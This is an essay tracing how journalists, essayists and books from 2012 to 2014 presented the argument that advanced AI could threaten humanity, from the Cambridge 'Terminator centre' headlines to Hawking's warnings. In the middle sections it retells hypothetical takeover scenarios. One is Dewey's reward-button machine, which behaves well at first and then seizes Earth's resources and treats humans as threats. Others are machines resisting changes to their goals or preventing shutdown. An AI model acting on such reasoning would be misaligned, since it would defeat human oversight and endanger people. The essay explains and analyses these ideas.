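In Price's account, the machines are dangerous because they are very capable and don't care about people, whereas the film's Skynet sees people as enemies. Price's argument doesn't depend on hatred, since his gorillas are in trouble even though people don't hate them. But a sceptical reader who thinks the danger is hatred can dismiss it by pointing out that computers don't hate anyone, which Price would accept.

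Most of the stories included this correction. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* quoted Price on intelligences that are "simply indifferent to us and to things we consider valuable", and Metro also mentioned indifference. But the film usually came first. BBC News put the line about machines that are not malicious in its second-to-last paragraph. SiliconANGLE introduced the same line by saying that people should worry about more than "just a malicious threat", which made malice the main danger and indifference an additional one. A more apt film could also mislead readers. HAL, who kills to protect his mission, is fairly close to what Price had in mind, but Legge called him "malevolent" in the sentence after Price's quote.

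The film also gives the software a metal body, which people can fight or lock out. Several readers of Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* thought of AI in this way. One thought that an AI without legs, hands or an internet connection could do little more than make noise. Another suggested stopping machines from launching nuclear missiles by keeping the missiles off the network and having a person press the button. Someone replied that it would take only one foolish human to connect the missiles to the network. That reply is closer to the founders' argument, because a capable program could work through people and networks and might never need a robot.

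In the film, the trouble starts when Skynet becomes conscious, which leads people to mistake consciousness for the warning sign. One Slashdot reader expected a series of improved Watsons to come before any very advanced system, and expected them to be refined search engines, not "feeling and conspiring humanoid intelligences". That forecast is reasonable, but it is reassuring only if feeling is what makes a machine dangerous. Dice raised the better objection that Apple's assistant Siri could barely find film times without a mistake. Price's argument does depend on machines becoming competent, but this objection counts most strongly against an early date, and Price was talking about this century or the next.

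The university and Rees also contributed to these changes. The university's announcement mentioned Kubrick's *2001* and carried a picture labelled "Light cycles", the name of the vehicles in the film *Tron*. An undated page on Cambridge's engineering website, *We ask the experts*, has the subtitle "Will robots take over the world?" Rees, explaining the centre on American radio, said that computer networks might "develop a mind of their own".

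### Rees on the appeal of unlikely risks

He said it on *On the Media*, a WNYC Studios public radio programme about journalism. The host, Brooke Gladstone, opened with a clip from *The Terminator* in which the soldier Kyle Reese describes the machine's "hyper alloy combat chassis". She told listeners that academics in England were looking into whether something like it might one day happen, and introduced Martin Rees as no relation to Kyle Reese.

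Rees was an odd guest to follow that clip, because he was the founder least concerned about machines. The Oxford project manager wrote on LessWrong that Price and Tallinn were very concerned about AI, while Rees put biological risks first and was known for offering to bet on a biological disaster that would kill about a million people. On the programme, Rees listed nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change before computers. When Gladstone asked which existential risk he thought least likely, he named the one in the clip. He said he hoped that a runaway computer catastrophe had no probability at all, "but I don't know".

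He compared the centre to insurance. People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down, and he thought it worth a small investment to understand disasters so serious that even one would be too many. He thought people worried too much about train crashes and carcinogens in food, while hardly anyone was thinking about the larger dangers, so "flaky scare mongers" might take over the subject.

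Gladstone, herself a journalist, then said that journalists loved nothing more than stories about imminent destruction, and Rees added that it helped to have pictures of "the Terminator and all that". She admitted that the amount of coverage depended almost directly on the amount of possible mayhem, and that the likelihood of the event hardly mattered. Rees agreed that the "most journalistically appealing risks" might be the least probable, and said the world needed academics to direct attention to serious ones that people were still in denial about.

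Rees also gave great weight to how bad a disaster would be, but he wanted to weigh the damage together with the probability, and the centre was supposed to find out which risks were probable enough to deserve attention. The editors' habit that Gladstone described leaves out the probability, though it can look like a rough version of Rees's argument. An editor who ignores probability will give the most space to whichever catastrophe has the best pictures, and that week it was the one Rees ranked last.

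### Is ridicule a reason for disbelief?

Ridicule was a common response. An English professor who studied superheroes wrote an open letter to the centre, *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, in The Hooded Utilitarian. He was pleased to have found people willing to look sillier than he did, since they were taking "James Cameron's robot holocaust seriously".

The Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on an Oxford blog about practical ethics, is the most careful response to this mockery. It begins with a list of that week's headlines and asks when a strange risk is worth researching. If experts disagreed about whether a nearby asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay astronomers to find out, even if a hit was unlikely. Nobody would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons, because it is too improbable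 to begin with. Many people dismiss the risk from machine intelligence in the same way, and the post argues that they do so before checking whether any expert disagrees.

The blogger calls the shortcut they use the "silliness heuristic": people judge from the surface of a message whether it deserves any thought. A claim can seem silly for several reasons:

- It sounds absurd or goes against common sense (epistemic silliness).
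- It would make no difference to the listener if it were true (practical silliness).
- Taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish or link them to low-status people (social silliness).
- It has few supporters, offends against something sacred, or would harm the community to discuss (political silliness).

Only the first of these has much to do with whether the claim is true, and even there people tend to judge by resemblance without estimating a probability. A serious claim also starts to look silly when it appears beside a silly picture, whatever its merits. The post describes a loop in which editors who want a striking contrast use the best-known image of automation gone wrong, other outlets copy and distort the story, and journalists and readers base their idea of the subject on the result.

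The blogger accepts that the shortcut filters out a lot of nonsense, but objects that people learned what sounds silly from past experience, which is a poor guide to technologies that don't exist yet. This is a good argument against treating laughter as evidence. It does not show that the founders were right, since most ideas that sound absurd are wrong. The post also does not test whether the pictures changed anyone's mind.

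The comments on Slashdot are a small example. The first asked why AI was on the list at all, "seeing as it doesn't exist". Another told everyone they watched too many movies. Further down, someone told a story about two AI researchers. The first proposed making an AI safe by rewarding it whenever it saw a human smile. The second replied that the machine would get rid of the humans and keep photographs of them, because photographs smile more reliably. It could tell a person from a photograph, but nobody had told it that the difference mattered. Other readers gave this short version of the wrong-goal argument the site's top score. One reply turned it into a joke about survivors living under gun turrets that shot anyone who didn't look cheerful enough, which brought the story back to killing machines.

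Price was still answering dismissals of this kind eleven years later. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticised a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a risk to the whole species, he suggested a very rough ceiling equal to the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. A commenter on the Oxford post had considered a much lower limit of one in 7 billion a year, at which a danger that killed everyone would cause about one expected death a year. Neither limit is an estimate of the risk from AI. The commenter also conceded that the chance of a mistake in the analysis would easily exceed probabilities this small.

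### What the founders got out of it

Price had expected ridicule. In the announcement he acknowledged that the ideas could seem far-fetched, and called it "an additional danger" if sociological reasons kept real risks from being seriously investigated. He thought Cambridge could protect the subject by giving it academic respectability. But that respectability was also part of what made the jokes work because, as the Oxford post put it, "staid old Cambridge looking at wild future threats is a good story".

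Still, the founders wanted the attention. The centre had no employees then and was still looking for money. The project manager at Oxford, who was in contact with the founders, described the coverage as the result of a deliberate, well-organised "media splash". He thought even getting the term "existential risk" into circulation was a gain, and another reader guessed that the number of people who knew it had doubled several times in a day. Rees told Gladstone that he was amazed at the generally positive response to a big article in a British newspaper, and hoped to "exert a bit of propaganda". CSER reposted some of the coverage on its website, including a French report, *La destruction de l'humanité par la technologie*, that mentioned both *2001* and *The Terminator* in its first sentence.

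The film was arguably a useful starting point, because someone who had never thought about machine takeover would probably find it easier to grasp than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". One LessWrong reader said that conversations usually went from the Terminator to drones, then to Skynet, and finally to general AI and how to make it friendly, and that people stopped wherever they felt comfortable. Most of that week's headlines went no further than the Terminator. Another reader thought that if journalists had to use Hollywood, they should at least separate the humanoid killer, which was "worse than useless" as an illustration, from a computer network that launches nuclear missiles, which was not completely far-fetched.

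The centre took longer to appear than the stories implied. Metro reported that a team of scientists was "preparing for the worst", but the earliest CSER appointment in the staff list of *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's account for a national research assessment, is from 2015. By then the centre's people had become more selective about the press. In *Article in the Guardian about CSER*, another LessWrong discussion, someone from the centre explained that they had chosen the newspaper because of earlier good experiences, and had been encouraged when the journalist asked for background reading. The journalist turned out to dislike technology for quite different reasons, such as social media's effect on society.

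### Killer robots

The Terminator also linked machine takeover to a separate argument about weapons. *Cambridge apocalypse scenarios include H-bombs, asteroids and Terminator robots* (2012), a report on the new centre by the space-industry site Seradata, moved straight from AI to drones and computer-controlled missile launches. When a Slashdot reader said that no dangerous AI existed, others likewise cited Predator drones, armed sentry guns and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

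Five months later, in April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. It wanted a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Such a weapon doesn't need to be very intelligent. One Slashdot reader had described a sentry gun that fired at anything that moved as a complicated, reusable anti-personnel mine. The campaigners were worried that machines would kill the wrong people while doing roughly what an army had deployed them to do, whereas Price was worried about a machine more capable than its makers, which might have no weapons.

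The campaign's name suited the red-eyed robot that had illustrated the Cambridge stories. The picture fitted this subject somewhat better, because the campaign was about machines that kill, though not about machines that rebel as Skynet does. A reader who saw the picture above both stories could easily conclude that they were about one danger, and that banning the weapons would deal with it. A ban would do little about the machines Price described, which threaten people by using up what they need to live.

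## How did books and long articles explain the argument?

In two short paragraphs for the Associated Press, Hui told readers that a machine might harm people without hating them. She had no room to explain why anyone should expect a machine to behave like that. Several essays and two books published between 2012 and 2014 devoted much of their length to that question.

### An example to replace the robot army

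In March 2012, some months before the Cambridge headlines, Nick Bostrom complained about the films in an interview with the journalist Ross Andersen for The Atlantic. He said Hollywood usually showed the risk from AI as an invading robot army, fought off by "some muscular human hero wielding a machine gun", and that if AI did drive humanity extinct, no such battle would take place. He was more worried about engineered diseases in the near term, and counted AI among the longer-term dangers. Gizmodo's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* reprinted the first few questions, ending well before the remark about Hollywood. In that extract Bostrom mentioned machine intelligence only once, as a technology that might lead to new weapons.

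Andersen returned to the subject at much greater length in *Omens* (2013), an essay for the online magazine Aeon. He had spent a week with Bostrom in Oxford and visited a museum there with him in December, soon after the Terminator stories. He opened with a dinosaur bone that an Oxford professor mistook for a giant's in 1676, and much of the essay is about extinction, the stars and the absence of aliens. For the part about AI, he relied mainly on Daniel Dewey, a former Google engineer who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

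Andersen first asked how anyone knew that the human brain was not the upper limit of intelligence. Dewey answered that the ancient Greeks knew about heredity, reproduction, limited resources and death. He said those facts are all a person needs to work out natural selection, but people still took thousands of years to do it. He thought a machine designed to make inferences could do it much faster. Dewey's colleague Stuart Armstrong had told Andersen that even a small lead in intelligence might be decisive. Armstrong said humans are only slightly more intelligent than chimpanzees, but there are seven billion humans and chimpanzees are endangered.

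Andersen then warned readers not to picture the machine as a very clever person. Empathy limits what people will do to reach a goal, but it came from evolution and culture, and a machine could be intelligent without it. Bostrom suggested thinking of an AI as a force of nature, strong but indifferent like a hurricane. A chess program is ruthless too, but this doesn't worry people because it can only choose chess moves, unlike a system that acts in the physical world. Dewey believed that most goals, if a machine pursued them far enough, would leave no room for people. Such a machine might take the Earth apart to build solar panels, and consider human interests about as much as builders consider an ant colony.

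Dewey's longest example is a machine that answers engineering questions, with a button on its side. Its makers have designed it to collect as many button presses as it can over the entire future, and they press the button whenever an answer is right. They expect the machine to earn presses by answering well, and at first it does. It adds safety features that nobody asked for, so people use it more and tell it more about the world. One day they ask for a cure for a rare disease. The machine gives them the genetic sequence of a virus, and what they make from it is a microscopic factory under the machine's control. The machine then converts a large part of the Earth into equipment for pressing and protecting the button. It ranks humans near the top of its list of threats, which also includes asteroids, because they could interfere with the button.

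In this story the machine helps people for the same reason that it later destroys them, so its good behaviour in the early years would be poor evidence that it was safe. A reader could not learn this from Skynet, which turns on people as soon as it becomes aware. The microscopic factory is the story's weak point, because someone who doesn't believe in it may reject the whole story, although the point about early good behaviour would hold for any other route to power. Andersen imagined sealing the machine in an Alaskan mountain, shielded from radio waves and able to communicate only "yes" and "no". Dewey replied that the makers would be building a system "that is your enemy" and putting it in a cage. He presumably meant that its goal conflicted with theirs, but the word "enemy" caused trouble because the films would describe the machine the same way.

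Neither man gave a date. Andersen wrote that general AI could be ten major insights away, and that each might take an Einstein. He also reported signs of progress, including a program that had learned to play a three-dimensional version of Pac-Man without anyone telling it the rules. When Andersen asked whether AI was the most severe threat humanity faced, Dewey said he wasn't sure and called it "a hypothesis we are holding lightly".

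### Furniture and seat belts

Huw Price put his own case to readers of The New York Times on 27 January 2013, two months after other people had summarised it for him. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, began with the taxi ride on which Jaan Tallinn had told him about his fears, and then set out an argument with three premises:

- Human intelligence has its present level and shape because of biological accidents. The brain has to fit through a birth canal, for example, and run on a limited supply of energy.
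- That intelligence has hardly changed for thousands of years, and it explains why humans dominate other species. Price compared it to Mount Fuji, a peak on which people have always lived.
- Technology is likely to get round the biological limits, by altering human minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only faster and better.

He argued that if all three are true, the most important constant in human life may start to change, and nobody has good reason to be confident that people would come through it reasonably well.

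Price expected readers to object to the third premise, since many of them doubted that a machine could ever be intelligent. He advised them to ask what intelligence does. Humans control their environment better than other animals do, and the question for Price was whether machines could control it better still. His example was a "dumb optimizer" with the simple goal of producing IKEA furniture, which calculates that it could make vastly more by taking over resources that people need to survive. He pointed out that nobody expects an automated furniture factory to write philosophy, and asked whether that made it any less dangerous. Like Bostrom's paperclip example, this one illustrates how a machine could threaten people without hating them.

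Price asked readers who thought machines would stall at some point whether AI could match a fish, or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, he wanted to know what biology had done next that no machine could do. This is a strong reply to someone who says "never", but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the danger is twenty years away or five hundred. Price admitted this. He claimed no great expertise, had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, and mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who found AI far-fetched compared with designer bacteria.

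Price ended with a comparison he took from Tallinn. Most people agree that wearing a seat belt makes sense, even though an accident is unlikely and the belt occasionally makes things worse. People can estimate how often a belt helps from long experience of car crashes, but there is no such record for AI, so the comparison supports taking some precautions without showing how much they are worth. Price also noticed that some people leave the belt off because caution isn't cool, and thought catastrophic risk had a similar image problem.

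Price's article was clear, but a LessWrong user who shared it under the title *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* complained that the newspaper's commenters had all missed the point. The user found this frustrating because the commenters did not seem unintelligent. However, the user already knew the whole argument before reading the article.

### Would a chess computer want a spaceship?

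James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in 2013, taking his title from I. J. Good. A writer in the New Statesman (2023) described Good's later change of mind as central to the book. In 1965 Good had set the condition that the machine be docile. He later came to think that self-improving machines would also amend their own programming and would weaken or outwit any rule requiring them to be friendly to humans, and that they might then destroy people inadvertently, without caring.

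The best-known review of Barrat's book was *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published on The New Yorker's website on 24 October 2013. Marcus wrote that most people dismissed this sort of fear as "silly science-fiction drivel", but that Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried". Marcus traced the core of that case to Steve Omohundro, who gave the example of a robot designed to play chess that might try to build a spaceship to get more resources. Barrat added that such a system might attack people before they could become a threat.

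Marcus wrote that Barrat had assumed the point about the spaceship too easily, since Deep Blue and other chess computers had never shown the slightest interest in acquiring resources. It is fair to ask for evidence, but Deep Blue is a poor test because it could only play chess.

Marcus then warned readers against complacency, because machines' goals could change as they got smarter. Omohundro had a different worry. His robot would seek a spaceship for the sake of chess, and its goal never changes. A machine that develops new goals is much closer to Skynet in *The Terminator*. So even a careful reviewer with space to explain the argument moved partway back to the film's version. Barrat had made this easier by describing the dangerous system as "self-aware", which readers who knew the film would probably understand as waking up.

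Marcus was more specific about timing than Andersen or Price. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in less than two decades. Marcus's own estimate was at least double that, mainly because computers had made so little progress with common sense. But he thought machines would probably be smarter than people at almost everything before the end of the century, and that in a hundred years nobody would care how long it had taken. In December 2013, someone started a discussion titled *Our Final Invention* (2013) on the website MetaFilter by saying that superior machines were, by some estimates, only thirty years away. One of the first replies asked how many years AI had been "only thirty years away", and 28 people marked it as a favourite.

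A guest blogger for Scientific American welcomed Barrat's *Our Final Invention* as a book from outside the small circle of scholars and enthusiasts to which, along with science fiction, the argument had mainly been confined. Ten years later, a writer in the New Statesman still called it "arresting, compelling and prescient". That writer had the benefit of hindsight, and academics had received the book less warmly.

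### A dense book becomes a best-seller

One of those academics, Miles Brundage of Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press, July 2014) in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it, including "journalistic books" such as Barrat's.

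Bostrom named two claims that the essayists had explained through examples. The "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that a system can be good at planning whatever its goal. Brundage illustrated it with someone as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The "instrumental convergence thesis" generalizes Omohundro's point, and one of the useful steps it covers is keeping one's final goal unchanged. The two theses answer Marcus's doubt more directly than he did, because a capable chess machine would have a reason to resist any change to its goal, but they don't show that anyone will build such a machine.

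Bostrom also offered a simple formula for how fast intelligence might grow:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Human engineers supply most of the effort at first, but Bostrom suggested that a system might pass a "crossover point" after which it supplies most of the effort itself. If that effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If the difficulty instead rises in proportion to the effort, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate, with no explosion.

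The critics Brundage cited doubted different parts of this picture. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that a technology advances faster when it gets more funding, a rough measure of effort. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought difficulty might rise so steeply that machines would reach a limit, and added that people might face the same limit. The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether one project could pull so far ahead of everyone else. He argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had hardly settled the matter.

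He was nevertheless convinced that Bostrom had demolished what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody need take the future risks of AI seriously today. A reader could accept this modest conclusion while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Bostrom wrote only that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and might come considerably sooner or much later. Brundage was less impressed by the chapters on society. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but said little about which technologies he meant or how to do this. He also wanted rival AI projects to collaborate, but didn't explain how to get competing companies to do so.

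The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book a "dense meditation" and a curious one to find on the Times best-seller list, and Motherboard called it a "surprise best-seller". Elon Musk had recommended it within weeks of publication. Another review, which the peace-research network TRANSCEND reposted, described it as "an astonishing book with an alarming thesis". When the online magazine Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, its editors said the book was partly responsible for reviving discussion of the topic.

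### The films returned in the summaries

The essayists mostly explained the argument without referring to science fiction films. Price named none, and Marcus mentioned *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as reasons why people dismissed the subject. Andersen compared the Terminator to NASA's Curiosity rover, which chooses interesting rocks on Mars and vaporises them with a laser. Aeon illustrated his essay with pictures of an abandoned town near Chernobyl, a distant galaxy, and Bostrom beneath a dinosaur skeleton. The astronomy website Centauri Dreams called the essay "superb" and recommended it as a piece about the future of the human species.

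People who passed the material on were less careful. Gizmodo's io9 quoted Andersen's warning against treating an AI as a person, but told its readers that "for these thinkers" AI was a much deadlier threat than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. Dewey, one of those thinkers, had told Andersen that he wasn't sure. Slate used the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines" for an extract from *Superintelligence* about the relation between intelligence and goals, probably the most abstract idea in the book. In *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a MetaFilter user linked to the extract and introduced Bostrom as a philosopher with detailed arguments "in support of your fears of Skynet". The Week titled an explainer "Rise of the machines", although it told readers that nobody knew what would happen and that superintelligence might cure cancer.

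These are only a few examples, but they suggest that long works conveyed the argument accurately mainly to people who read the originals. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom included a complaint that both sides of the debate had been caricatured. Boyd (2015), a blogger, quoted that passage and linked to the profile under the magazine's own headline, "The Doomsday Invention". Sceptical journalists also simplified the argument. Brundage described a series of opinion pieces that claimed to debunk Bostrom's admirers by listing what current AI could not do, although Bostrom had never said that the machines he warned about were nearly ready.

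## How did Stephen Hawking become the best-known voice of the warning?

A few months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, the physicist Stephen Hawking put his name to a six-paragraph article on the same subject. He had already made headlines in 2001 by warning about intelligent computers. In 2014 he repeated the warning in the article, then on an American comedy show, and finally in a BBC interview about the equipment he used to speak. By February 2015 journalists were using his words to introduce the subject.

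### One article, published twice

In April 2014 The Huffington Post, an American news site that also carried blogs by outside contributors, ran *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), by Hawking and three co-authors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, was the only AI researcher of the four. Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

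The four scientists tied their article to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film that opened that weekend. Johnny Depp plays a dying AI researcher whose wife copies his mind into a computer, where it becomes enormously powerful. They began by admitting that such a film makes it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but warned that doing so could be "our worst mistake ever". A blogger who reposted the article remarked that Hawking did not often co-write opinion pieces, "especially one related to a blockbuster movie".

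Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published the text again on 1 May in The Independent, a British newspaper, with only a few words changed from the Huffington Post version. The film is now "playing in cinemas", the Cambridge centre's name is correct, and the word "small" is gone from "small non-profit institutes", the phrase for the groups that study the risk. The reader who shared the link on LessWrong, in *Hawking on AI*, noticed that the site had already discussed almost the same text.

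The headlines had much less in common. The Huffington Post's was a pun on the film's title and named neither Hawking nor the film. The Independent began its headline with "Stephen Hawking:", mentioned *Transcendence*, and asked "are we taking AI seriously enough?" It put the question in quotation marks as if Hawking had said it, but the question appears nowhere in the article. The Independent credited "a group of leading scientists" in the line beneath, but the photograph was of Hawking, and the paper named the other three only at the foot of the page.

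According to The Atlantic, the Huffington Post version drew little notice. Other outlets soon picked up the version in The Independent. In the trade magazine Electronic Design, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* named all four scientists. On the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, Renstrom's *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence* presented the article as Hawking's own and described him as "warning us against developing artificial intelligence", although the four had not argued against developing it.

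The wording hardly changed, so it can't explain why the article did better in May. Hawking's name at the front of the headline is a plausible explanation, and the film's name may have helped. But other factors may have contributed. A national newspaper has different readers from a blog, journalists may be more willing to follow up a story from another newspaper, and the earlier version may have helped the later one. Hawking and the film also appeared in the Huffington Post text, so the two versions differed only in how prominently they displayed them.

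The Huffington Post version also drew some attention. By 22 April a blogger had copied part of it under a new title, *We should take Skynet seriously*. The wellness author Deepak Chopra published a reply, *Why "Intelligent" Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old*, in which he admitted to smiling through most of the article.

### Who organised it

Tegmark organised the article, although Hawking got the headline. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traced it to a meeting of about thirty students, professors and others at his house on 15 March 2014. The group wanted to bring research on AI safety into the mainstream, and Wilczek suggested starting with an opinion piece that would make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark recruited Hawking, whom he knew through physics, and Russell, whom he had not yet met. The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the piece, so Tegmark posted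 it on his Huffington Post blog.

His account of what happened next conflicts with The Atlantic's. Arianna Huffington, the site's co-founder, told him she would put the article at the top of the front page, and he believed this set off a wave of coverage that lasted the rest of the year. He was writing three years later about a project of his own, and he did not credit The Independent. The disagreement is hard to settle without figures for how many people read each version.

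Much of the wording was probably Tegmark's as well. In *Life As We Know It*, an earlier essay for Edge, he wrote that no physical law stops particles from forming something that computes better than a brain. He credited Good with realising in 1965 what would follow, and predicted that whoever or whatever controlled such machines would outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders. The 2014 article repeats all of this in nearly the same words. Tegmark also proposed in the essay that society should spend at least 1 per cent of its income studying the singularity if there was even a 1 per cent chance of one within a lifetime, but the article left this out.

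It is unclear how much of the article Hawking wrote. MIT News described it as co-authored by Tegmark and did not mention Hawking, while Naff wrote in *Cosmic Quest* that Tegmark had "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". But Hawking seems to have cared about the subject, since he had raised it without Tegmark in 2001, and the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* describes him as a "long-time collaborator".

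The article named that institute, CSER, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as nearly the only places doing serious research on these dangers. Readers could not tell how closely the four scientists were tied to these institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted in an announcement by Cambridge's philosophy faculty, and CSER publicised the article as the work of its advisers. Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute that spring with his wife and three others, including Jaan Tallinn, and he called the article the institute's first project. The founders celebrated its incorporation on 23 May, three weeks after the article appeared in The Independent.

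The biographical notes beneath the article omitted all of these connections. The connections were unpaid and don't make the argument wrong, but a reader could easily have thought that four eminent scientists had spontaneously raised the alarm, when the article was the start of what Tegmark called a campaign.

### What the four scientists argued

They wrote that AI research was progressing rapidly, and cited self-driving cars, Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as symptoms of an "IT arms race". They reasoned that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnified intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. Creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", but it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

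They then divided the risks by how soon they might arrive:

- In the near term, armies might deploy weapons that choose and kill their own targets.
- In the medium term, AI might make the economy much richer while also causing great disruption.
- Further ahead, an intelligence explosion could leave people unable to control the machines.

They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". They called for more research, and more thought from everyone, about how to get the benefits and avoid the dangers.

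The case for the long-term risk was thin. No physical law rules out superhuman machines, but that doesn't make them likely or near. To convey urgency, the four imagined that an alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, and that humanity had replied that it would leave the lights on. The comparison makes neglect look foolish, but it assumes that superhuman machines are definitely coming and that somebody knows roughly when, which a sceptic disputes. It also presents AI as a powerful stranger, although people would have built the machines.

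The article left out the argument about badly chosen goals, so it didn't explain why a machine that nobody controlled would do harm. Readers could trust the four scientists' judgement or rely on a reason they had seen in a film.

The people who shared the article mostly kept the long-term risk. None of their new titles mentioned weapons or jobs, the dangers that readers could most easily check against current events. In late May another blogger reposted the whole Huffington Post text, including those two risks, under the heading "Beware of Super Machines: Steven Hawking". The heading named only Hawking, one of the article's four authors, and misspelled his first name.

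### An interview with a comedian

On 15 June 2014 Hawking was the first guest in a new interview series on *Last Week Tonight*, John Oliver's satirical news programme on the American channel HBO. Salon (2014) reported the next day that the two had discussed the article and why Hawking was wary of AI.

In Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, Oliver attributed to Hawking the article's line that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history. He added that it might also be the last, but left out the end of the sentence, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". He then asked whether robots were going to destroy humanity, and whether this was a scientific argument or "the pitch for an amazing movie".

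Hawking replied that AI could be "a real danger in the not-too-distant future", because it could design improvements to itself and outsmart everyone. Oliver asked why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot, though Hawking had not mentioned robots. "You would lose," Hawking told him. When Oliver suggested unplugging it, Hawking told a joke about scientists who build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. The computer answers "There is now", and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn it off. Omohundro had earlier made the same point seriously, that an AI could stop people from shutting it down.

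Some headlines misreported Hawking's joke. The Daily Dot's *Stephen Hawking tells John Oliver he's an idiot* went on to claim that he had said robots "will destroy us". HuffPost UK's *John Oliver 'Will Be Killed By Robots' Says Stephen Hawking* put quotation marks around words he had not spoken. Few readers can have taken this literally, but both headlines changed "could" to "will", and it was Oliver who had brought up robots, as an interviewer had in 2001. Business Insider's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver* quoted Hawking accurately, in a story about how funny he was.

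### One answer to the BBC

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. In late 2014 the chip maker Intel gave him a new system, built with help from SwiftKey, a British company that made a keyboard app for smartphones. The software predicted his next word from the words he had used before, so he had less to type. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* said that it "learns how the professor thinks", which made it sound much more like a mind than it was. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* compared the software to predictive texting on a phone.

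Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, interviewed Hawking because of the new system, and the BBC published the interview on 2 December. The system used a basic form of AI, so Cellan-Jones asked him about AI. Hawking's answer to that one question made headlines around the world.

Hawking said that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had been very useful. He then gave the warning that made the news: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", would be unable to compete and "would be superseded". A later book excerpt, Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016), quotes the warning with "I think" at the beginning, a small sign of personal opinion that is missing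 from the BBC's written report.

Hawking's reasoning had changed little since 2001. He had proposed a remedy that year, and the 2014 article had proposed another, but the BBC reported no remedy. He also did not say why a machine that overtook people would end the human race. "Superseded" might mean that humans die out, or only that they stop being in charge, though most readers would probably picture humans dying out.

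The BBC's report was more balanced than its headline. It mentioned fears about jobs, gave Elon Musk's warning a single sentence, and quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less gloomy. Carpenter believed that people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". But he also thought it impossible to know whether a machine that exceeded human intelligence would help people, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them, as Hawking feared.

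Cellan-Jones also wrote a longer analysis for the BBC, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* The page had a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*, and it opened with the claim that the end of the human race was "in sight" if people developed full AI. Hawking had said only that this could happen. The rest of the analysis was calmer. Ben Medlock, a co-founder of SwiftKey, welcomed Hawking's intervention but advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". An Oxford philosopher discussed autonomous weapons, and Medlock described a driverless car that has to choose between protecting its passenger and protecting somebody outside. The later part of the analysis therefore covered some of the near-term dangers that reports of the earlier article had left out.

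### What other newsrooms kept

Other news organisations rewrote the BBC's report within hours. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, kept much of it in *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014). The Independent kept less in *Stephen Hawking: AI could be the end of humanity*, and the Associated Press cut it to four sentences.

| Report | Reason Hawking was talking about AI | Other opinion | Danger as the opening describes it |
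|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | A question about his speech system | Carpenter, hopeful but unsure | Efforts to create thinking machines threaten "our very existence" |
| RNZ | A question about his speech system | Carpenter, hopeful | Efforts to create thinking machines "could spell the end of the human race" |
| The Independent | A question about his speech system | None | AI "could end the human race" |
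| Associated Press | None given | None | The rise of AI could make the human race "extinct" |

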